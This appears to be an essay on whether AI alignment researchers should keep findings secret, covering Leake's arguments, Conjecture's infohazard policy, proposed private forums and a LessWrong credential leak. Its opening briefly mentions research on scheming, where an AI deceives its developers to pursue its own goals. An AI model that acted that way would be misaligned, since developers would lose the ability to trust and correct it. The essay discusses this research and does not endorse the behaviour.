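Transformer's article on the field around 2025 argues that AI safety researchers have gained speed by working outside universities but lost scrutiny and public trust. Natural language processing researchers complained that newcomers to interpretability didn't engage with mainstream venues and kept reinventing existing methods. Another group compared research on scheming, in which an AI deceives its developers to pursue its own goals, with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes. They worried that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected AI to be dangerous might be reading too much into its behaviour.

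These losses are real, but fear of helping capabilities explains little of them. The AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in machine learning venues. They usually told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. But if more of them also followed Leake's advice, outsiders would lose the blog posts and preprints they can read now.

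AI companies restrict publication for commercial reasons too. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checking papers for unflattering implications. A former researcher there thought claims about how good AI would be were much easier to get approved than claims about its downsides. A general norm of secrecy could give a company a respectable excuse for holding back bad news, although Leake did not intend this.

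Openness is not always the better policy in other fields. A commenter on Leake's post recalled the long dispute in computer security over whether to reveal flaws in software. A movement called antisec argued that researchers should keep attacks secret because they are hard to invent and easy to copy, but it had little lasting influence. Another commenter thought that AI was currently more like research that makes biological viruses more dangerous, because nobody can reliably defend against what others might build with the results. A software company, by contrast, can usually fix a flaw once it knows about it. Physicists' early discretion about fission may also have given the Manhattan Project a decisive lead, but that project employed enough scientists to criticise one another's work in secret, and a researcher working alone has no such colleagues. Sudden silence can also be informative.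 *Can Knowledge Hurt You*, an explainer on infohazards, warns that a well-prepared adversary may notice that a subject is missing and infer that it is important.

### Dignity and the small team

Leake's critics and supporters both appealed to Yudkowsky's idea of "dignity". He thought humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment, and proposed that people aim to fail with more dignity, which he measured by humanity's log odds of survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Going from a 1% to a 2% chance adds about one bit, and so does going from 50% to 67%. By this measure, small improvements are worth making even when success looks hopeless.

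Leake wrote that solving alignment would be harder but not impossible if nobody published, and "that's what dignity is about". A commenter had been about to cite the same idea against Leake, because it seemed undignified to stop discussing the problem in public for fear of helping OpenAI go slightly faster. Somebody objected that Yudkowsky defines dignity by the chance of survival. The reply was that a more secretive LessWrong would lower that chance. The appeal to dignity therefore doesn't settle the disagreement.

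Yudkowsky's own example slightly favours the critics. He credited Chris Olah's interpretability research with making it more likely that somebody would at least try to read an AI's intentions and warn the company's managers. People can only try to adapt Olah's methods if they know about them, though colleagues could learn them privately.

When someone asked for an alternative to publishing, Leake replied that one could always just not publish, though Leake wished there were something better. Not publishing may still do harm. Christiano denied that there was any "default 'safe' option" for information about capabilities, since keeping the public ignorant could also be catastrophic.

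Leake apparently wrote a reply to Beren's essay that makes a more ambitious case for secrecy, although the stored copy doesn't name its author. On this view, solving alignment is more like a single engineering project than a field of research. The team needs only the facts useful to the project, and small groups do build very large things, such as compilers and game engines. Some of the important insights will also help capabilities, so the work has to be at least partly private.

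The comparison leaves out several differences. People who write a compiler know what it should do, can run it to see whether it works, and rely on decades of published computer science. There is no agreed specification for an aligned superintelligence, and Leake believes that a failed attempt could be fatal. Information theory, which commenters in the same discussion credited largely to Claude Shannon, may be a better precedent. A colleague who shared his office developed an important early use of it, an efficient code for correcting errors in messages. This suggests that one person or a small group can produce a central idea, but it doesn't help much in deciding beforehand whom to include.

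The participant who suggested saying "trade secrets" instead of "exfohazards" meant it mainly for governments, other organisations and the ordinary engineers a project might eventually hire. They thought unfamiliar jargon would mislead these groups more than a familiar phrase would. But the phrase may not reassure governments. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) lists trade secrets among sceptics' reasons for opposing transparency about AI, while patients, defendants and regulators want to know how AI affects decisions about people's lives.

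### What Leake conceded

Leake's position in the comments was much milder than in the post. One critic hoped Leake didn't mean to discourage people from publishing work whose balance of effects was uncertain. The critic argued that anything that helped alignment more in expectation should be published, and that if the world ended anyway, there would be no reward for not having hastened it. Leake agreed, explaining that the post was meant to make people weigh the decision and consider that they might be overestimating the value of publishing, because many seemed to publish by default.

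Leake also named topics that tend to be good to publish. They mostly concern outer alignment, the question of what goal an AI should have rather than how to make it adopt that goal. They included decision theory, corrigibility (how to build an AI that lets people correct it) and QACI, Leake's own proposal for defining a good goal mathematically. Leake thought that even some of these could backfire as RLHF had. Others also doubted that such topics were safe to publish. One thought that merely saying "agency" in connection with AI advanced capabilities. Another thought that work on embedded agency, the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, could be harmful because a working theory would help people give an AI a goal.

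The exceptions cover much of Leake's own field, which may look convenient, but Leake may also have chosen that field because it seemed safer. More importantly, the exceptions loosen the general rule. Publishing on decision theory while admitting that it might backfire means accepting a small risk for a larger expected benefit, which is how most of the critics wanted authors to decide. Yet the post itself says that research is almost never more helpful to alignment than to capabilities, and ends by telling people who can't post something that improves others' judgement to "just shut up" and post nothing. Someone who read only the post would take away a far stricter rule than the one Leake defended underneath it.

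## Ways to share research privately

Most replies to Leake's 2022 post welcomed the idea of a private platform. One commenter wanted LessWrong to let anyone start a research group and post privately to it. Another thought alignment organisations could use the same tool to keep their own projects separate, as Yudkowsky often suggests. But someone who had been thinking along similar lines felt uneasy about the social effects of an explicit, community-wide list of "trusted people". The commenter didn't specify the effects, but people left off such a list would presumably want to know why. Choosing readers for each post avoids a single list, although an option like "everyone at MIRI" would partly recreate the problem.

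Others thought the plan underestimated spies. One commenter argued that anyone serious about dangerous information has to plan for the intelligence services of rival superpowers, and that a website can do little against them. A private section might then hide ideas from everyone except the most capable and dangerous organisations. Another commenter said that governments would get a copy of anything on LessWrong if they wanted it. To prevent this, an author would have to write on paper or on a computer that physically can't connect to the internet, hand out only paper copies, and discuss them only where there are no microphones. Someone who apparently worked on the site agreed that it couldn't withstand a state, or even a "determined individual".

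### Spies and ordinary readers

These warnings are about a government stealing a secret that it wants. Leake worried mainly about capabilities researchers coming across a useful idea on a public site. The commenter who recommended paper doubted that governments cared much, and thought LessWrong's users were very unlikely to have secrets a government would want. An access list can't stop an intelligence service, but it may still be good enough for most of what Leake wanted to share. It can keep a post out of the feeds and search results where ordinary researchers would notice it, and it makes AI companies less likely to collect the post as training data.

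Some attackers fit neither description, because they break into whatever they can. RobertM, a LessWrong administrator, reported that someone had used an old access key to the site's Amazon cloud account to generate millions of tokens of text with Anthropic's Claude models. This probably happened around October 2024, since a commenter connected it with a 3 October story by the news site Krebs on Security (2024) about criminals who use stolen cloud credentials to run sexual chatbots.

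The LessWrong team didn't know how the key had leaked. Most of the ways an attacker could have found it would also have exposed the login details for the site's database, which holds users' drafts and messages. The team had no specific evidence that the attacker had read any of this. The database also contained keys to other language-model services, which anyone looking through it would easily have found. Nobody seemed to have used those keys, which is weak evidence that the attacker didn't look through the database.

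A LessWrong administrator published *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked* in April 2026, the day after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. The administrator asked users not to keep highly sensitive information in drafts or private messages. A breach could expose both, along with deleted comments, earlier versions of published posts, and records of which posts each person had read. The team had "no immediate plans to change anything" because it was small and usually preferred speed to security.

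The administrator thought that criminals would most likely scan a stolen database for passwords and cryptocurrency keys and ignore the rest. A commenter was less sure, because a large share of AI researchers use LessWrong and their drafts could be valuable to anyone interested in AI. Gwern proposed emailing users their old private messages and then deleting the messages from the site. A team member replied that this would be too annoying, and put the chance of an attacker broadcasting everyone's messages below 5%. Several people recommended or already used the encrypted messenger Signal for sensitive conversations. Signal seems like the obvious precaution for two people, but it doesn't provide a library that a whole field can search.

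### Conjecture's rules and Orthogonal's practice

When Leake announced Orthogonal in 2023, the plan was to use unlisted posts as "a reasonable default" for sharing work outside the organisation. Leake named Conjecture's policy as a sensible precedent for sharing work within it.

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* sorts projects into three levels. Only people on a written list, which can include outsiders, may know about a secret project. Whole groups may know about a private project, for example everybody at Conjecture and another alignment organisation. Anyone may know about a public project, though staff should still use discretion. Conjecture applies the levels to whole projects where possible, because people find it easier to keep track of one secret than many.

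The company justified the short lists with a calculation. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping all of the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all do so is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. At 99% each, it is about 74%. With five people at 95%, it would be about 77%, and with 100 people at 99%, about 37%. The calculation makes the crude assumption that each person's lapses are independent, but it shows why a long list of trusted readers can be risky even if everyone on it deserves to be there.

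An "infohazard coordinator" knows about every secret and private project. At Conjecture, this was Connor Leahy, the chief executive. Anyone could ask him to make a new project secret, and he had to justify a refusal. Any technical project that could conceivably advance capabilities was supposed to start out secret. To add a reader, a member first spoke to the project's leader and then gave the other members a chance to object. Leahy settled disputes. He could also veto a reader the members had unanimously chosen, but was supposed to do so only if he had private information about that person.

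Publishing was harder, because every member had to agree, and so did a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano and the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth for this outside group. The group is a small version of the list of trusted people that worried the commenter in 2022, except that its members would judge what to release instead of getting access to everything.

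Conjecture's examples of dangerous information include code, techniques and theories that make training faster. They also include the fact that the company is using, or is interested in, a published technique. This matches Leake's view that drawing attention to a public idea can do harm.

One reader wanted help deciding whether an idea is hazardous, but found that apart from these examples the policy mostly describes a process. It leaves the decision to the judgement of the project's leader and the coordinator. Another reader pointed out that a coordinator with power over many projects but little contact with them will slow them all down. A team might wait months to show its work to three useful colleagues because the coordinator is always busy. Someone else noticed that secrets become harder to release as more people learn them, because every member has to agree to relax a project's secrecy.

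Conjecture designed the policy to prevent accidental leaks and left protection against spies to other rules, so it fits Leake's main concern well. But it relies heavily on things that an online community doesn't have. Conjecture can dismiss an employee who leaks on purpose, and it asks staff to sign nondisclosure agreements. When it shares secrets with other organisations, it relies mostly on the threat that a leaker's reputation would be ruined, which it thought sufficient while the field was small.

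Leake later unlisted some posts that had already been public, which protects them less than unlisting them from the start would have. Conjecture tells its staff to assume that anything shared publicly will stay public, and warns that trying to hide it can attract more attention. LessWrong's administrator noted that mirrors and archives often hold copies of public posts, and that the site can't make anyone delete them. Unlisting an old post can still stop new readers from finding it by chance. How much that helps depends on how many of the people Leake worried about had already seen it.

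Unlisted posts are also harder for potential supporters to find. One commenter on Orthogonal's announcement said they had at first dismissed the group because its outlook seemed too similar to MIRI's. After someone prompted them to look closer, they read Orthogonal's more important posts and donated $15,000, though they still thought the group was unlikely to make a difference.

### What a listener owes the speaker

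Besides rules on who may hear an idea, researchers need to know what they may do with it afterwards. Thane Ruthenis proposed in a post a norm of not sharing information that would be exfohazardous on somebody else's view of AI risk, even if you think that view is wrong. LessWrong's index page *Information Hazards* dates the post to 19 December 2023.

Ruthenis's reason is that alignment researchers have very different views of the danger, and each tends to find the others' views ridiculous. One of them may be roughly right, but nobody can tell which from the outside. If everybody passes on whatever seems harmless to them, a dangerous idea will leak through people who don't see the danger. Researchers who expect this will stop confiding in each other.

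Taken literally, the norm would let anyone stop you from discussing any topic. Ruthenis gave the example of a stranger in the street who says that birds are an exfohazard and must never be mentioned again. The norm therefore lets you talk about an idea if you already knew it or if your own research later leads you to it. Ideally, this exception would be a matter of degree. If you are confident that you would have discovered the idea yourself a week later, the person who told you could ask you to stay silent only for that week. Ruthenis wasn't sure that people could be trusted to apply this version.

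The norm is attractive because telling someone an idea doesn't make them more likely to spread it, so speakers can confide more safely. Ruthenis admitted that the listener might still use the idea in their own work, or half-consciously follow a line of research that leads back to it and then believe they found it independently.

A commenter called the norm terrible, reading it to mean that if Alice describes her research to you and Bob considers it exfohazardous, you can't mention it to anybody. The commenter saw no reason to defer to Bob, who has nothing to do with the research, when some people consider everything exfohazardous. Leake replied that only the view of the person who told you counts, which here is Alice. Ruthenis confirmed this and explained that the ambiguity had gone unnoticed through a few attempts at rewording the summary. The commenter endorsed the narrower rule but thought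 it followed from the more general rule that you shouldn't share what people tell you if they wouldn't want you to.

That seems right, and it makes the norm much less demanding than it first appears. Its remaining distinctive feature is the time limit, which is hard to apply. If the researcher who worked out why neural networks train better after a slow start explains it to a colleague, the colleague may think they would have worked it out by Friday. Explanations often seem obvious once heard, so the colleague will probably underestimate how long it would have taken them. A fixed period agreed in advance would be cruder but easier to keep to.

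### Designs for a private forum

In 2024 Leake wrote that there was no infrastructure for sharing research privately. One commenter replied that there never would be, because a community large enough to compete with its adversaries would be noticeable enough for them to send spies. The commenter argued that dividing the community into small compartments would keep spies out but leave it without enough intellectual life to solve alignment. The commenter soon softened this position and suggested that a site could limit the damage by monitoring what people read.

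Another comment, perhaps from the same person, gave a more detailed version of this idea, with the deliberately dull name "Marked Posts". Members in good standing would see a post's title and abstract in their feeds. To open the post, they would click to declare that they were going to read it, and the author, the administrators and other members would see a receipt. If somebody opened an unusually large number of posts, the site would freeze their access and alert people who had read many of the same ones. Those people would then talk to the reader about the theory. A real enthusiast would enjoy the conversation and could get a higher limit, but a spy might struggle with it. New members would need an endorsement from an existing member, and the site would flag anyone who endorsed too many people too quickly.

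The user dirk pointed out that a reader can take screenshots and the receipts will show nothing unusual, so the design can't protect any particular post. The limits would still make it harder for a few spies to copy the whole library, and after a leak the receipts would narrow down the suspects. But Leake worries about single ideas, and one screenshot is enough to leak an idea. Even the title and abstract could reveal it. The receipts would also record who knows what, and anyone who stole the database would get that record too.

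Another commenter proposed a copy of the Alignment Forum that encrypts every post. Each member would have a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key, which unlocks it and never leaves the member's device. An author would choose who could read a post, and their browser would encrypt it for those readers before uploading it. The server would hold only unreadable text, so a break-in like the one at LessWrong would reveal far less.

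One commenter objected that people lose their encryption keys. They said that everyone they knew who had used encrypted chat on the messaging service Element had lost theirs, and they wanted a reliable way to replace keys and recover accounts before building anything important on encryption. The proposer answered that Signal worked well. The commenter replied that Signal doesn't even try to transfer old encrypted messages to a new session, so its users may not notice what they have lost. Losing old messages matters much more for a research archive than for chat, because a post may become useful years later. Encryption also can't stop chosen readers from taking screenshots.

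LawrenceC suggests that researchers form lasting working groups whose members trust each other highly, such as research organisations. They would share ideas internally, consider the side effects before publishing, and perhaps release the work to wider circles in stages. This needs no new software, and many alignment organisations already do it. Members are less likely to leak screenshots than users of either forum, because people who have worked together for years have more to lose by betraying each other. However, an isolated group can miss an error that an outsider would spot, and an independent researcher with no trusted colleagues has no group to join.

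niplav and a co-author described a scheme that would pay people to keep quiet instead of helping them share. A researcher writes up a dangerous idea and computes its hash, a short string that works like a fingerprint of the text but can't be turned back into it. An organisation stores only the hash. If somebody else later publishes the idea, the researcher sends in the original text, the organisation checks that it matches the hash, and the researcher gets a reward for having stayed silent.

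One suggested formula for the reward is *d* × *t*/*n* + *p* × √*d*, where *d* is the danger, *t* the time since discovery, *n* the number of people who found the idea, and *p* the chance that someone else would have discovered it. The reward would partly compensate authors for the credit they give up. But the second term pays more for ideas that others would soon have found, and keeping those secret achieves least. niplav did not want to reward people for hunting down obscure hazards, but recognised that the scheme might encourage this. The scheme is called Bad IDEA because the pair thought it would probably do more harm than good in biosecurity, though they thought it would do more good than harm for AI capabilities.

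### What exists in 2026

None of these platforms appears to have become a working service by 2026. An earlier attempt suggests that secrecy technology wasn't the main obstacle. In September 2022, *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* proposed a central hub where anyone could easily submit work but few people could read it. It gave the example of an independent researcher who finds a trick that makes models both safer and much faster to train, but has no trusted contacts to share it with.

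The hub needed people with wide access who would read the submissions, notice when two researchers should talk, and put them in touch. It wasn't meant to resist elaborate espionage, since a rival could more easily hire a senior researcher for a lot of money. The author consulted about a dozen people in the field. They thought the hub might be useful if it became widely used, but it didn't solve a problem that any of them had, and nobody was keen to read the submissions. The author also came to expect that people in large organisations would submit only what they would publish openly, and dropped the plan.

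A commenter objected that a collective problem can be real even if no individual feels it, and proposed a single shared space without fine-grained permissions, which would need no coordinators. That would be easier to run, but every member would see everything, so it wouldn't offer the selective access Leake wanted. The author advised lone researchers to get to know people through training programmes or polite emails, or to avoid questionable topics altogether. The author had dropped several lines of research for that reason.

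LessWrong already offered part of what Leake asked for. Four years before Leake's post, authors could share an unpublished draft with specific users, who could read and comment on it, according to *LW Update 2018 07 27 Sharing Drafts* (2018). None of the replies to Leake mentioned this feature. It was easy to overlook because readers got no notification and could find a shared draft only by editing the web address by hand. The team postponed sharing with groups, and early users wanted a reliable way to share with the same people each time.

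In March 2026 LessWrong introduced a new editor, described in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors can let anyone who has a draft's link comment on it or edit it, so a shared draft works much like Leake's unlisted posts. They can also give the link to an AI assistant such as Claude or OpenAI's Codex, which can read the draft and suggest changes. This sends the unpublished idea to a company that builds frontier AI, which is a concern for anyone following Leake's advice.
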